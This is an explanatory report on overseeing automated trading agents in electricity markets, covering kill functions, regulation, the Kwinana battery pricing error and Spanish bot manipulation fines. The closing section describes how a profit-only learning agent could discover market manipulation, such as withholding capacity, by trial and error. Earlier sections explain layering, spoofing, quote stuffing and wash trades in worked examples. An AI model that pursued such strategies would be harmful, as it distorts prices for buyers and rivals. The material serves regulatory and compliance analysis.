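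Australia's five-minute dispatch leaves more time for people to check bids. A bid has no effect until the next dispatch calculation, so one trader could in principle check one change per interval for one battery. But according to AEMC, some renewable and storage operators change their bids several times within one interval, and the market received well over a million bids in October 2021, or more than 110 per interval. The financial markets association AFMA does not find this worrying in itself. In its 2026 submission to a review of the bidding guidelines, AFMA points out that batteries have to manage their stored energy across several markets and time frames, so they need to rebid far more often than conventional plants.

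The Australian Energy Regulator (AER), which enforces the market's rules, reports in its *Automated bidding and utilisation of third party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026) that automated bidding programs, or auto-bidders, now make the vast majority of rebids from renewable plants and batteries. In practice, people approve the strategy rather than each bid. Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026) describes a typical sequence in which a trader changes a setting, such as raising a battery's minimum discharge price from AU$150 to AU$300, and the software then writes and submits the new bids. Fluence sells such software and was arguing against a proposal to label automated rebids, but its description is plausible.

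A trader who approves the AU$300 setting has not seen the bids that follow from it. The regulator considers the risk higher where software sends bids straight to the market operator and the firm cannot verify or adjust them first, according to *Electricity Market Participants on Notice* (2026), a summary of the guidance by the law firm K&L Gates.

Most firms therefore let the agent trade and have somebody watch it. The damage a faulty agent can do depends on how long it takes for the alarm to sound, the person to react and the cancellation to go through. Suppose an agent wrongly buys 2 MWh every five seconds. If these delays are 5 seconds, 60 seconds and 1 second, it makes about 13 purchases, or 26 MWh. If the trader is away from the desk and takes ten minutes to react, the agent makes about 121 purchases, or 242 MWh. A position limit of 30 MWh would have stopped it after 75 seconds without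 anyone intervening. A person is more useful when the agent breaks no limit but is trading badly, for example on a weather forecast that stopped updating an hour ago.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which covers algorithmic trading by investment firms, requires real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event. Both the trader in charge and a risk function that does not report to that trader must monitor the trading.

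In five-minute dispatch, a trader who spots a bad bid can replace it before the next calculation, but an automated bid can then displace the replacement. According to pdView's manual for the Australian bidding program pdBidr, the program builds its bids on a reference bid set by the trader. If the trader sends a new reference bid through another system just before the program submits its own bid, the program's bid arrives later and displaces the trader's, even though it is based on the old reference bid. The program then checks for this conflict and resubmits the trader's version in time for the next calculation. Without such a check, a firm might think the trader's bid was still in force after the program had replaced it.

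Human intervention can also weaken a control, since a trader in a hurry may approve an order that the software correctly flagged. Peter Willis and Kathryn Parker, lawyers at Bird & Bird, report in *Are you ready for REMIT II?* that the UK's financial regulator expects firms to have "hard blocks" that an individual trader cannot override, and warnings that nobody can dismiss unread. Regulation 2017/589 lets an investment firm submit a blocked order only in exceptional cases, after the risk function has checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

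Reviewing trades afterwards comes too late to stop them, but it can reveal patterns that nobody could have seen by looking at one order at a time. An investment firm's surveillance software must be able to replay past orders, and it normally has to flag suspicious ones by the start of the next trading day. Nord Pool likewise advises that checks for manipulation rarely need to run close to real time.

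### How a kill function works

A kill function is an emergency command that immediately cancels an agent's unexecuted orders. Suppose a firm has twelve open orders on an exchange: seven from its wind agent, three from its battery agent and two from a trader. An out-of-date forecast has led the wind agent to sell energy that the wind farm won't produce, and an alarm sounds.

Nord Pool advises firms to settle in advance which circumstances justify the command, who gives it and whether a second person must agree. A second approval prevents some needless stops, but the agent keeps trading while the two people confer. Some stops are automatic. Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to count how often a strategy has repeated itself and to have the system disable itself after a preset number of repetitions.

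The software then has to find the right orders, which it can do only if each one is labelled with the agent that placed it. Investment firms must be able to trace every order to the algorithm responsible, and to the trader, desk or client. In power markets, Nord Pool suggests giving each agent its own name in the field that exchanges already use for the trader's identity. Without such labels, a firm that wants to cancel a wind agent's seven orders has to cancel all twelve of its open orders, which also stops a battery agent that was working properly.

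Next, the software sends cancellations to every exchange where the agent has orders. Other traders may accept some of the orders before the cancellations arrive, and those trades stand. If that happens to two of the seven, the firm has sold more than it had when the alarm sounded, so it should take its position from the exchange's records, not the agent's. It also has to block the agent's connection, because an agent that finds its orders missing may send them again.

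A stop command works only if it reaches the exchange, so Nord Pool recommends remote access or a robust backup that still works when the firm loses its internet connection.

A milder command, which Nord Pool calls a suspend function, stops the agent from sending new orders but leaves its existing ones in the market. This disturbs other traders less, but the agent no longer updates the prices of those orders. If the wind agent has offered 20 MWh at €70 and the market price jumps to €150, somebody will take the offer, and the firm will have sold the energy for €1,600 less than it was worth.

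Restarting an agent needs as much care as stopping it. In Nord Pool's scheme, the firm decides beforehand who confirms that the underlying problem is solved, who approves the restart and who carries it out. The agent's record of its position may be wrong, particularly if a trader has bought or sold while the agent was stopped, so the firm should reload that record before the restart.

### Which firms must have one

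Article 12 of Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms that trade algorithmically to have a kill function. These firms deal in financial instruments, which include shares, bonds and many electricity futures. REMIT's Article 5a applies instead to market participants that use algorithms to trade wholesale energy products, such as a wind farm owner who buys back power in the intraday market.

Article 5a requires "effective business continuity arrangements to deal with any failure" of the trading systems. It does not mention a kill function, but Nord Pool treats one as a crucial part of those arrangements.

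| | Regulation 2017/589 | REMIT Article 5a |
|---|---|---|
| **Firms bound** | Investment firms that trade algorithmically | Market participants that trade wholesale energy products algorithmically |
| **Cancelling orders** | Immediately, for any or all orders on any or all venues | No specific rule |
| **Tracing orders** | To the algorithm and to the trader, desk or client | No specific rule |
| **Monitoring** | In real time, by the trader and an independent risk function | "Properly monitored" |
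| **Alerts** | Within five seconds | No deadline |
| **Open positions after a stop** | The firm needs another way to manage them | Covered only by the general duty to deal with failures |
| **Testing the continuity plan** | Every year | No set interval |

Article 5a leaves the duties under financial law in place, so a firm that trades both kinds of product may have to meet both sets of rules. Willis and Parker expect no energy-market equivalent of the detailed regulation, because Article 5a does not provide for one. The general wording allows firms to fit their controls to their business. Willis and Parker suggest that the operator of a single small battery is likely to need less sophisticated systems than a firm trading large volumes at high frequency. But a firm without a kill function can argue that it has broken no explicit rule, and a regulator would have to show that the firm's arrangements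 were ineffective.

Supervision is also difficult when one company's algorithm decides how a battery should run and another company places the orders. Willis and Parker conclude that Article 5a binds the company placing the orders. That company may have no access to the algorithm, so it needs at least the power to block the resulting orders and a contract that requires the other company to be reachable by phone.

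### When stopping makes things worse

Suppose a firm stops an agent ten minutes before trading closes, while the agent is 50 MWh short. Other traders are offering energy at €120 per MWh, so covering the shortfall would cost €6,000. If the firm buys nothing and the imbalance price is €400 per MWh, it pays €20,000. Stopping the agent without covering the shortfall has then cost the firm an extra €14,000, which may well be more than it would have lost from the fault that prompted the stop.

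Cancelling everything is the right response if nobody knows what is wrong with the agent or whether its data are sound. It leaves the whole 50 MWh to be settled at the imbalance price, so the firm risks a loss but is not certain to make one. At an imbalance price of €60 per MWh, the firm would pay €3,000, half the cost of covering.

The firm can instead let the agent make only trades that reduce its open position. The software cancels the agent's orders to sell and allows it to buy up to 50 MWh in total, including open orders. This works if the fault was in the strategy, for example if the agent kept reversing its own trades, but not if the recorded position is wrong. After a lost confirmation, for example, every duplicate purchase will appear to reduce the open position. The agent also needs a price limit, because with a corrupted price forecast it might pay €2,000 per MWh, or €100,000 in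 total, to avoid a bill of €20,000.

A trader who takes over can use judgement but needs time to understand the situation. If the trader takes three minutes to respond to the alarm and two to check the position with the exchange, five minutes remain before trading closes. The shortfall may also be uneven, say 5, 10, 15 and 20 MWh in the four quarter-hours, so the trader has to make several purchases. The trader might buy 30 MWh in that time, at an average of €130.

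A simple fallback program can start immediately. It might buy 5 MWh every minute at up to a fixed price, stop at 50 MWh and do nothing else. It will probably pay slightly more than a good agent because it does not wait for better offers. It should take its prices and position from a different source than the agent does, or the same corrupted data may cause both to fail.

| Response | Energy bought before closing | Total cost if the imbalance price is €400 | Total cost if it is €60 |
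|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel everything | None | €20,000 | €3,000 |
| Agent may only reduce its position | 50 MWh at €120 | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| Trader takes over | 30 MWh at €130 | €11,900 | €5,100 |
| Fallback program | 50 MWh at €125 | €6,250 | €6,250 |

Cancelling everything can be either the cheapest or the most expensive option, and the firm can't know which beforehand. The fallback program's cost hardly varies, as long as enough energy is on offer below its price limit. If the same fault had appeared six hours before closing, the firm could have cancelled everything at little risk and left a trader to sort out the position. A firm should therefore write its plan for a stop in advance and base it on how much trading time is left.

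In Australia, a plant's last valid bid stays in force until the firm replaces it, even if the firm switches off the bidding software. Suppose a battery holds 200 MWh and its last bid offers 100 MW for the whole evening. After two hours the battery will be empty, but the bid will still offer power that it cannot supply. AEMC notes that the rules require every participant to have bids that it can comply with at all times, so to stop an auto-bidder safely, the firm also has to submit a new bid.

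### What exchanges and system operators can do

If a firm cannot stop its agent, the exchange may be able to. Exchange rules typically let the exchange cancel a member's orders, halt trading in a product or suspend a member's automated access, as OMIE did with Axpo. Some exchanges also have circuit breakers, which pause trading automatically when a price moves too far too quickly. Regulation 2017/589 requires an investment firm's monitoring software to alert staff when one of its algorithms triggers a circuit breaker. The exchange and the regulator must be able to reach those staff at all times, and the firm must test its contact procedures for nights and weekends.

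An exchange knows much less about an agent's orders than the firm using the agent does. It can see that someone is buying 50 MWh at rising prices, but not whether the agent has malfunctioned or the firm needs to replace power from a failed turbine. A trading halt shortly before closing also affects every other firm that still has a position to correct.

System operators act on power stations and batteries rather than on trading orders. AEMO, which runs both the market and the grid in eastern Australia, can direct a plant to run regardless of its bid if grid security requires it. It can also suspend the market, as it did for more than a week in June 2022 during a supply crisis unrelated to trading agents.

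An agent that doesn't receive an instruction of this kind can make the wrong trade. Suppose a European system operator orders a wind farm to cut its output from 100 MW to 60 MW for an hour because a power line is overloaded, and supplies the missing energy from elsewhere at its own expense. An agent that has data only on the lower output will calculate that the farm is 40 MWh short and buy energy the farm doesn't need. The firm has to pass the instruction on to the agent or stop the agent for that hour.

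### Who is there at night

Australia's rules require each participant to have appropriate personnel available at all times to respond immediately to AEMO's dispatch instructions. AEMC's staff paper says this means people, not machines. AEMC staff had heard that some bidding teams shrink to one trader overnight, or to none if an auto-bidder is running. The paper treats this as a breach and argues that such rules achieve little unless someone periodically checks whether firms follow them. The evidence is hearsay, with no firm named and no count of how many do it. But firms have an obvious incentive to cut overnight staffing, and probably more than one or two do it.

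The rule may also require less than it appears to. It covers dispatch instructions, so a firm could argue that it complies if a control-room operator can start and stop the battery, even if the operator cannot access the auto-bidder. Supervising the agent requires someone who can read its bids, change its settings and withdraw it.

AER's *Semi Scheduled Generator Compliance Bulletin* (2025), addressed mainly to wind and solar farms, reminds owners that their obligations apply around the clock and that they need enough staff to meet them. Owners may outsource the work but remain liable, and in AER's experience, extensive outsourcing creates its own problems.

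Staffing one desk at all times takes 168 hours a week, or at least five people after allowing for holidays and illness. Much of what the operator of a small battery saves by using an auto-bidder is the cost of employing those people.

Nord Pool allows a firm without a night desk to pay a third party to watch its agent, provided that someone with access to the kill function is monitoring whenever the agent is active. One person can then watch agents for many clients, which works as long as faults occur one at a time. If twenty clients use the same vendor's program and an update breaks it, that person will have to respond to twenty alarms at once.

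Nord Pool also suggests an operator presence control, or dead man's switch. The agent messages the person on duty at regular intervals and continues trading only if that person confirms. This keeps the agent from running unattended for long, but a confirmation does not show that the person has looked at the orders. If nobody answers, the agent stops with whatever position it holds, so an unstaffed desk also needs a fallback program.

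### The Kwinana battery

The measures described so far depend on a person or an automatic check detecting a problem. In Western Australia, an error in a battery's trading software inflated prices for eight months.

The battery belongs to Synergy, a state-owned company that is the largest electricity retailer in Western Australia and the largest generator in the state's wholesale market, which is separate from the eastern market. The first Kwinana battery can deliver 100 MW for two hours. According to Synergy's slides, it began commercial operation in October 2023, so the error, which dates from late 2023, was present at or near the start.

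Sellers in this market may not offer electricity at more than their reasonable cost of production. In September 2026 the state's Economic Regulation Authority (ERA) announced that a software error had caused Synergy to offer the battery's energy at inflated prices. RenewEconomy's *Big battery owner slapped with hefty fine for pushing up power prices* quotes the ERA's estimate that the error added about AU$9.5 million to wholesale costs over the eight months and earned Synergy around AU$850,000 in revenue. The ERA fined Synergy AU$1.2 million, which is about AU$350,000 more than Synergy gained and about an eighth of what the error cost the market. *Synergy fined AU$1.2 million over Kwinana battery software error* (Heynes, 2026) reports that the amount reflected Synergy's gain, the duration of the breach and its effect on costs, but also the company's cooperation and its repair of the software.

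The cost to the market was eleven times Synergy's gain because an inflated offer that sets the clearing price raises what buyers pay for all the energy sold in that interval. Much of the extra money presumably went to other generators. The ERA found breaches in 83 five-minute dispatch intervals, which total less than seven hours, or about one interval in 840 over the eight months. If those intervals account for the whole AU$9.5 million, they cost the market an average of about AU$114,000 each.

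RenewEconomy also connects the fine with the battery charging when prices were high, but this was probably not the error behind the fine. The ERA's finding, as quoted, concerns inflated offers of energy from late 2023, while SolarQuotes' *Are Synergy’s Batteries Gaming WA’s Power Market?* discusses the charging as an open question about the company's conduct in 2026. An analyst at the data firm Modo Energy had pointed out that charging at high prices makes no sense for a battery on its own, but can pay off for a company whose power stations earn more at the same time, so an owner like Synergy can gain from a high price.

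Synergy corrected the error once it became aware of it, according to Heynes, and nothing suggests that it lacked the means to do so earlier. An override did not help because nobody had a reason to use it. The offers must have been valid in form, or the market would not have used them. A loss limit would not have tripped, because the error made money. A watching trader would not easily have spotted the few intervals that mattered, because electricity prices jump often enough for a high one to look normal.

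To find the error, someone had to compare the offers with the battery's costs. If a battery charges at AU$60 per MWh and returns 85% of the energy, each megawatt-hour it sells costs 60 ÷ 0.85, or about AU$71, plus perhaps AU$10 for wear, which makes about AU$81. An evening offer of AU$250 looks ordinary on a trader's screen but far too high compared with that cost. The real calculation is harder, because energy sold now cannot be sold later at a better price, and the owner may be entitled to count that lost opportunity as a cost.

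Other faults stay hidden until something tests them. In 2019 the Hornsdale battery in South Australia offered to provide backup services if a power station failed, but did not deliver them when one did. AEMO learned of the problem only after trouble at a coal-fired station disrupted the network that October, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Australian Energy Market Operator says Hornsdale Power Reserve failed to meet ancillary services obligations*. A court later imposed a penalty of AU$900,000, according to the same site's *Hornsdale Power Reserve issued with penalty for failure to deliver contingency services*. A trader watching the battery's offers could not have seen the fault, because it appeared only in what the battery delivered.

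At Kwinana, a check the next day would have been fast enough. If the AU$9.5 million built up evenly, finding the error after one day would have limited the cost to about AU$39,000, and finding it after a month to about AU$1.2 million. The check would have needed its own calculation of the battery's costs, because a figure from the trading software might have contained the same error. Neither RenewEconomy nor Heynes reports what the fault was or how Synergy found it. Synergy must now give the ERA full details of the repair, and the ERA can require an independent audit. A similar error could do more damage today, because batteries set the state's real-time price in 86% of dispatch intervals in the first half of 2026, according to ERA figures that SolarQuotes cites.

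## When does automated trading count as market manipulation?

Synergy paid its fine for offers that nobody had meant to inflate. Western Australia's rule compares a seller's offers with its costs, so an honest mistake can break it. Rules against market manipulation rarely set such a clear test. They prohibit orders that mislead other traders or distort the price. Whether an order does either often depends on the orders around it and on why the firm sent it.

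### What REMIT prohibits

Article 5 of REMIT prohibits manipulation and attempted manipulation, and Article 2 defines both. An order or trade is manipulation if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply of, demand for or price of a wholesale energy product. A firm that offers 200 MWh it does not intend to sell gives such a signal, and the regulator does not have to show that the price moved.

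An order or trade is also manipulation if it secures a price at an artificial level, roughly one that supply and demand do not justify. The Spanish regulator, CNMC, applied this test to the gas trader Enérgya VM. The firm had set the last daily price of next-day gas at an artificial level in 32 trading sessions in late 2022, according to Agence Europe's *ACER welcomes decision to fine Enérgya VM Gestión de Energía €1 million*. REMIT allows a firm accused of securing an artificial price, but not one accused of giving misleading signals, to defend itself by proving that its reasons were legitimate and that it followed accepted market practice.

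The definition also covers fictitious devices and any other deception or contrivance that is likely to give false or misleading signals, such as declaring a working power station broken to sell other power at a higher price. Since the 2024 revision, the definition has explicitly included changing and withdrawing orders, which is most of what a trading agent does in continuous trading.

An attempt to manipulate the market is a breach even if it fails, but for attempts REMIT requires intention. CNMC fined Enet Energy €1 million for attempting to manipulate the Spanish gas market, as reported in GRIP's *Spanish regulator fines Enet Energy €1m for gas market manipulation attempt*. According to CNMC, the gas exchange had suspected the firm of selling in a way that pushed the price artificially low.

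The definition of completed manipulation through orders or trades does not mention intention. But national law sets the conditions for a fine, and in Spain the firm must have acted intentionally or negligently. CNMC relies on a 1991 judgment of Spain's Supreme Court, under which a firm acts intentionally if it means to carry out the prohibited act, even if it doesn't mean to break the law. A firm that deliberately floods an exchange therefore can't excuse itself by saying it thought flooding was legal.

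### Order patterns that mislead, and lawful ones that resemble them

Suppose the highest buy order for the 18:00 hour is 20 MWh at €70/MWh, and the lowest sell order is at €74. A firm wants to sell 20 MWh. Its agent offers the power at €73, then posts buy orders for 40 MWh each at €69, €68 and €67. Nobody is likely to sell to those orders while a better price is available, but the order book now appears to contain 120 MWh of extra demand. Other agents raise their bids, one of them pays €73, and the first agent cancels its buy orders. The firm has earned €60 more (20 MWh × €3/MWh) than it would have by selling at €70.

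Layering means placing several orders at different prices without intending to trade them. If the false volume is in one large order, or in several at the same price, it is called spoofing. In a newsletter on intraday trading, Nord Pool (2023) advises firms to protect their agents against both, for example by having them ignore a few orders at unusual prices.

Traders also cancel orders for legitimate reasons. A wind farm that is 20 MWh short may post a buy order at €69 and withdraw it when a new forecast shows more wind. The farm wanted the energy when it posted the order, and its forecast records can show that the cancellation followed a new forecast rather than a sale on the other side of the book. A market maker cancels far more often, but it is willing to trade on both sides. A single cancelled order is therefore little evidence of manipulation, but it is hard to find an innocent explanation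 when a trader withdraws large buy orders within a second of every sale.

Quote stuffing is flooding a trading venue with messages, which delays other traders. Suppose an exchange can process 1,000 messages a second, and a new forecast shows the wind is about to drop. A rival wants to raise the price of its 20 MWh sell order from €70 to €85 per MWh, but an agent has just put 10,000 pointless messages in the queue, followed by an order to buy at €70. The rival's change has to wait behind them, so the agent buys the 20 MWh for €300 less than the rival would have asked. The exchange then reports a price of €70, although the forecast already justified €85.

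A trading agent may send a burst of messages for legitimate reasons. If it has an order open for each of the day's 96 quarter-hours, a new forecast can lead it to change all 96 prices, and the firm wants each of the updated orders to be accepted. The order-to-trade ratio can't distinguish this burst from a manipulative one, because it counts messages regardless of their purpose.

In a wash trade, a firm trades with itself, which lets it create a price at almost no cost. Suppose the last trade was at €70 per MWh, and two of the firm's agents then trade 1 MWh with each other at €80. The firm pays itself, so it loses only the fees. Other firms' agents that use the last traded price as a reference may now raise their bids. If they bid €77, the firm can sell them 20 MWh for €140 more than it would have received at €70.

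Wash trades can also take up scarce capacity on power lines. Suppose electricity costs €50 per MWh in two neighbouring zones, and the line from the northern zone to the southern one has room for another 50 MWh. A firm fills the line by trading with itself, selling 50 MWh in the north and buying 50 MWh in the south. Later the wind picks up in the north and the price there falls to €40, while the price in the south rises to €60. The firm then buys 50 MWh in the north and sells 50 MWh in the south, earning 50 × €20 = €1,000. It has collected the value of the line's capacity without paying for it, and until it resold the energy, nobody else could use that capacity to send cheaper power south.

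The same trade would be legitimate for a firm that started with 50 MWh too much in the north and 50 MWh too little in the south, because the trade would balance both positions. Nord Pool advises such a firm to look for outside trading partners first. Two of a firm's agents with independent strategies may also trade with each other by chance. Nord Pool considers this unlikely to be manipulation, but recommends that the firm be able to document that it doesn't care whether its orders match internally or with outsiders.

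The last pattern, withholding capacity, involves no false orders. Suppose buyers need 250 MWh whatever the price. One firm owns two plants of 100 MWh each, with costs of €30 and €50 per MWh, and its rivals offer 100 MWh at €40 and 100 MWh at €90. If everyone offers all their capacity at cost, the auction clears at €50. The firm's cheaper plant makes a profit of €2,000, and its other plant breaks even. If the firm holds back the second plant, the price rises to €90 and the first plant's profit rises to €6,000. The buyers' bill rises from €12,500 to €22,500. Offering the second plant at €200 would have the same effect.

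An owner may keep a plant out of the auction because it is broken or because it is promised to the system operator as a reserve. Battery operators may be saving energy for an hour when they expect a higher price. These are good reasons, and a regulator can check them against maintenance records and forecasts. Deciding when a high offer becomes unlawful is much harder. REMIT's preamble relates an artificial price to the capacity that is actually available. This clearly covers a false claim that a plant is broken, but it is less clear whether it covers a plant openly offered at €200.

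### Algorithms that exist to help other algorithms

A firm can divide any of these patterns between two agents. In the layering example, one agent could post and cancel the buy orders while the other makes the sale. The first might lose €20 a day in fees and unwanted trades, and look like an unsuccessful market maker. The second might earn an extra €300 a day and look like an ordinary seller. Only someone who examines both agents' activity would notice that the sales always come just before the cancellations.

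Nord Pool therefore warns firms against "instrumental" algorithms, which exist to improve the profits of other algorithms rather than to make their own. It also tells firms that run several algorithms at once to check whether the algorithms together create a layering or spoofing pattern, even if each seems harmless alone.

The profit test is a useful warning sign but would make a poor legal rule. The fallback program in the previous section, which closes positions after a stop, makes no profit of its own and exists only to limit another agent's losses. It is still legitimate, because every order it sends is meant to trade. A loss-making agent should be judged by whether it would have any purpose if nobody else reacted to its orders.

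### The Spanish bots

In 2024 CNMC fined Neuro Energía, Gesternova and Axpo Iberia for using bots to get to the front of the queue for electricity exports to France. After Spain changed its price rules in May 2022, French prices were well above Spanish ones, and new export capacity often appeared in the continuous market at around 22:00. The first valid order placed after trading opened at 15:10 was still first in the queue at 22:00, because OMIE paused the orders for an evening auction and then restored them in their original order. If a buyer across the border was bidding €300/MWh for 50 MWh and the Spanish price was €120/MWh, first place was worth 50 × €180 = €9,000 for one hour.

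Neuro was a consultancy that traded for small electricity retailers using their digital certificates, which identify a firm to the exchange. OMIE first reported a suspicious pattern in December 2022, according to CNMC's *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a 35 agentes por presunta manipulación* (2024). Six firms were sending buy orders that clogged the queue until 15:10 and that OMIE then rejected as invalid. Seven other firms had sell orders that benefited. The buy orders were useful only to the sellers, which is the arrangement Nord Pool warns about, but spread across separate companies.

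CNMC opened proceedings against 35 firms in March 2023. Neuro's clients replied that they had given Neuro their certificates and knew nothing of its strategy. Some had received warnings from OMIE and passed them on to Neuro. One client, La Unión, said Neuro had called the problem a system error that was already fixed and had said the rules allowed five warnings a month. Another client, Renewable Ventures, said Neuro had defended its software as approved by the exchange. On the day the proceedings began, Neuro's general director accepted full responsibility in an email.

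On 4 October 2024, CNMC (2024) announced that it had fined Neuro €1,081,502 for conduct between 23 August 2022 and 15 March 2023. Neuro had coordinated the certificates of 34 firms, according to MLex's *Neuro Energía y Gestión fined for market manipulation at Spain-France border* (2024). According to a dissenting opinion in the Axpo case, the legal limit of 10% of annual turnover capped Neuro's fine, which implies that its turnover was about €10.8 million.

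Between 30 September and 30 December 2022, Gesternova, acting under its own name, sent 74,797 orders for next-day delivery, more than a third of all such orders on the exchange. OMIE accepted 1,669 of the firm's orders. On 8 October, for example, Gesternova sent 156 orders for the same hour and volume within 43 seconds. OMIE rejected the first 140 because trading had not yet opened. It accepted the next, sent at 15:10:02, which took first place in the queue, and rejected the other 15 because they exceeded the firm's capacity.

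CNMC calculated that Gesternova earned €6.83 million more from the export sales than it would have at the average day-ahead price. It fined the firm €6 million, the maximum for a serious infringement and about €830,000 less than that gain. One member of the panel, Carlos Aguilar Paredes, agreed that Gesternova had manipulated the market but wanted it to compensate the sellers it had displaced and to be barred from trading for at least as long as the conduct had lasted. He pointed out that OMIE had disabled the robot but had not stopped the firm itself from trading.

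Gesternova argued in its defence that no law defines quote stuffing, which appears only in ACER's guidance. That guidance is non-binding, as ACER (2024) acknowledges in the current edition. CNMC replied that the orders met REMIT's own definition of market manipulation, whatever the practice is called. Gesternova also said that it had not changed the price. CNMC answered that REMIT refers to signals about supply, demand *or* price, so misleading signals about supply are enough. Finally, Gesternova argued that the market rules rewarded speed and that it had only tried to be fast. CNMC accepted that firms may compete on speed, but said they may not do so by preventing the exchange from processing their rivals' orders.

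Axpo Iberia's case covers the same three months. The company sent 20,480 sell orders for the next day, of which OMIE rejected 89%, nearly all for breaching a minimum-output limit. Axpo cancelled more than half of the orders accepted around 15:10. CNMC estimated Axpo's gain at €367,470 and fined it €1.5 million, about four times as much. Aguilar Paredes dissented again, as he thought this fine was too low for deliberate conduct that had continued after warnings. ACER reported both fines on 20 December 2024.

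Axpo said that it had broken the minimum waiting time on only two days, in response to competitors' actions, and that the exchange, OMIE, had approved its software. CNMC replied that OMIE had approved the software but not this use of it. OMIE had disabled an application with the same identifier at both Axpo and Gesternova, so the two firms may have been using the same product.

Axpo's best argument was that its orders could not have misled competitors, who could not see them when submitting their own. CNMC answered that other traders had complained of uncertainty, and that Axpo had deceived the exchange's automatic processing system, which had to handle thousands of orders that the firm knew to be invalid. The orders clearly caused harm, because rivals lost their places in the queue and prices reached traders' screens late. But a court could reasonably disagree with CNMC, because REMIT requires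 a false or misleading signal about supply, demand or price, and it is hard to find one in an order that never reached the order book.

The firms could challenge the decisions before Spain's National High Court within two months. The decisions cannot show whether any firm did, so the findings are a regulator's, and a court may or may not have reviewed them.

People clearly chose the strategy. On 13 December 2022 OMIE told Gesternova that it had sent more than 20,000 messages in three minutes, which OMIE called abusive. Gesternova replied the same day that it knew the number and would have to send more the next day to stay competitive. Axpo apologised for a similar flood of messages and promised to prevent another, but OMIE recorded more within days. CNMC describes the software as a high-frequency algorithm, and nothing in the decisions suggests that it learned. These are real cases of manipulation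 by automated trading, but they don't show that an agent can come to manipulate a market by itself.

### Selling electricity that was not available

In 2021 Germany's energy regulator fined two market participants for manipulation connected with imbalances in the power system. According to Nord Pool, the regulator's position was that selling electricity that isn't available, without intending to generate or buy it, may breach REMIT. Such a sale gives other traders a false signal about supply.

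Nord Pool's account does not mention any role for automation, so the fines should not count as evidence about trading agents. The rule still matters to their designers. Suppose an agent can sell 50 MWh at €90 per MWh and forecasts an imbalance price of €60 per MWh. If it sells energy it does not have and never buys it back, its expected profit is 50 × €30 = €1,500. An agent designed only to maximise profit would always make that sale.

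A wind farm operator that sells 100 MWh and delivers 80 leaves the same kind of gap, but it expected to produce the full amount when it made the sale. National rules also differ. Nord Pool notes that some countries welcome an imbalance that helps the system, such as a surplus when the grid is short. An agent that is lawful in one country may therefore need a different reward or a stricter position limit in another.

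### When the owner did not foresee the strategy

Gesternova's emails made intent easy to prove. A case is harder when a learning agent finds a misleading strategy during training or live trading and its owner knows only that profits have risen. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the country.

Under REMIT, an agent's orders can be manipulation regardless of what its owner knew, because the test is whether the orders were likely to mislead. It is less certain that the owner would be fined. In Spain, if the owner did not intend the prohibited act, CNMC would probably have to prove negligence, for example that the firm never tested how the agent behaves when others react to its orders. The Spanish bot cases are no guide here, because CNMC found that Gesternova and Axpo had acted deliberately. A charge of attempted manipulation would fail without intention. Article 5a also requires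 the firm to have controls that keep its trading systems from being used in breach of REMIT. Nord Pool interpreted the draft article to mean that designers must consider how an algorithm could manipulate the market or be manipulated by others.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees most wholesale electricity markets in the United States, adopted its anti-manipulation rule in 2006. The rule prohibits fraud and deceit in connection with the electricity trades that FERC regulates. FERC treats any action meant to impair a well-functioning market as fraud, and it does not have to prove that anybody lost money. But it does have to prove that the firm acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and ordinary carelessness is not enough. Recklessness means, roughly, disregarding a danger so obvious that the firm must have been aware of it.

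An owner who tested the agent properly and had no sign of trouble would therefore probably not have breached the FERC rule. That changes if the owner lets the agent carry on after an exchange complains or a compliance officer notices the pattern, because the manipulation is then no longer unforeseen. A separate FERC rule prohibits sellers from giving market operators false or misleading information, even unintentionally, but a seller that took due care to prevent the error has a defence.

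In Australia, a generator must not make a bid that is false, misleading or likely to mislead. Each bid counts as a statement that the generator will not change it unless the conditions behind it change. The bid is false or misleading if the generator does not genuinely intend to honour it, or has no reasonable basis for that statement. Until 2016 the rule required generators to bid in good faith, which proved hard to enforce. In 2011 a court rejected the regulator's claim that the generator Stanwell had broken that earlier rule.

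Suppose a battery's agent has learned to offer 40 MW at AU$40 all afternoon, then move it to AU$300 just before dispatch. The low offers hold down the published price forecasts, so the owner of a slow-starting gas plant decides not to start it, and the evening price is higher as a result. The battery's owner may believe that the afternoon bids will stand. But if the agent moves the capacity every evening, whatever the conditions, the owner has no reasonable basis for telling the market so. The regulator could then have a case without proving what the owner intended, although it would still have to show that nothing relevant had changed before each rebid.

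| | REMIT | FERC's anti-manipulation rule | Australia's bidding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited conduct** | Misleading signals, artificial prices, deception, and attempts | Fraud or deceit in electricity trading | False or misleading bids |
| **Owner's state of mind** | Intention for attempts; otherwise national law decides when a fine is possible | Intention, knowledge or recklessness | No genuine intention to honour the bid, or no reasonable basis for it |
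| **Strategy the owner did not foresee** | Probably a breach, but a fine may depend on negligence | Probably no breach until the owner knows or is reckless | Can be a breach from the first bid |

The Australian rule is strict but narrow. It would not apply if the same agent offered its 40 MW at AU$300 from the start and left the offer unchanged, because the offer would be expensive but truthful. Under REMIT, a regulator could still argue that the price was artificial.

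## Can a learning agent discover manipulation by itself?

In Spain, people chose to flood the exchange and used software to do it. A learning agent could in principle arrive at a similar strategy without anyone choosing it. Training makes an agent more likely to repeat actions that earned a high reward. If the reward is based only on profit, training encourages an order that earns €60 by misleading other traders just as much as one that earns €60 because the agent's forecast was good.

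The withholding example from the previous section shows how an agent can discover manipulation by trial and error. The firm owns two plants, with costs of €30 and €50 per MWh, and its most expensive rival asks for €90. Suppose the firm's agent always offers the cheaper plant at cost and experiments with the price of the other. Raising that offer from €50 to €60 increases the firm's profit from €2,000 to €3,500. At €89 the profit is €7,850, because the cheaper plant earns €59 on each of its 100 MWh and the other earns €39 on each of the 50 MWh it sells. At €95 the rival's €90 plant takes the sale, and the firm's profit falls to €6,000. An agent that tries many prices and repeats the profitable ones will settle just below €90.

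A learning agent can discover manipulation by itself only if three conditions hold. It must be able to affect a price, or a measurement that determines a payment. It must be able to profit from that effect elsewhere or later, as the firm does here on its cheaper plant. And its training environment must reproduce both the effect and the profit. An agent bidding a 1 MW battery into a large auction can rarely move the price, so it has little manipulation to discover there.

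### Fixed prices in training, moving prices in use

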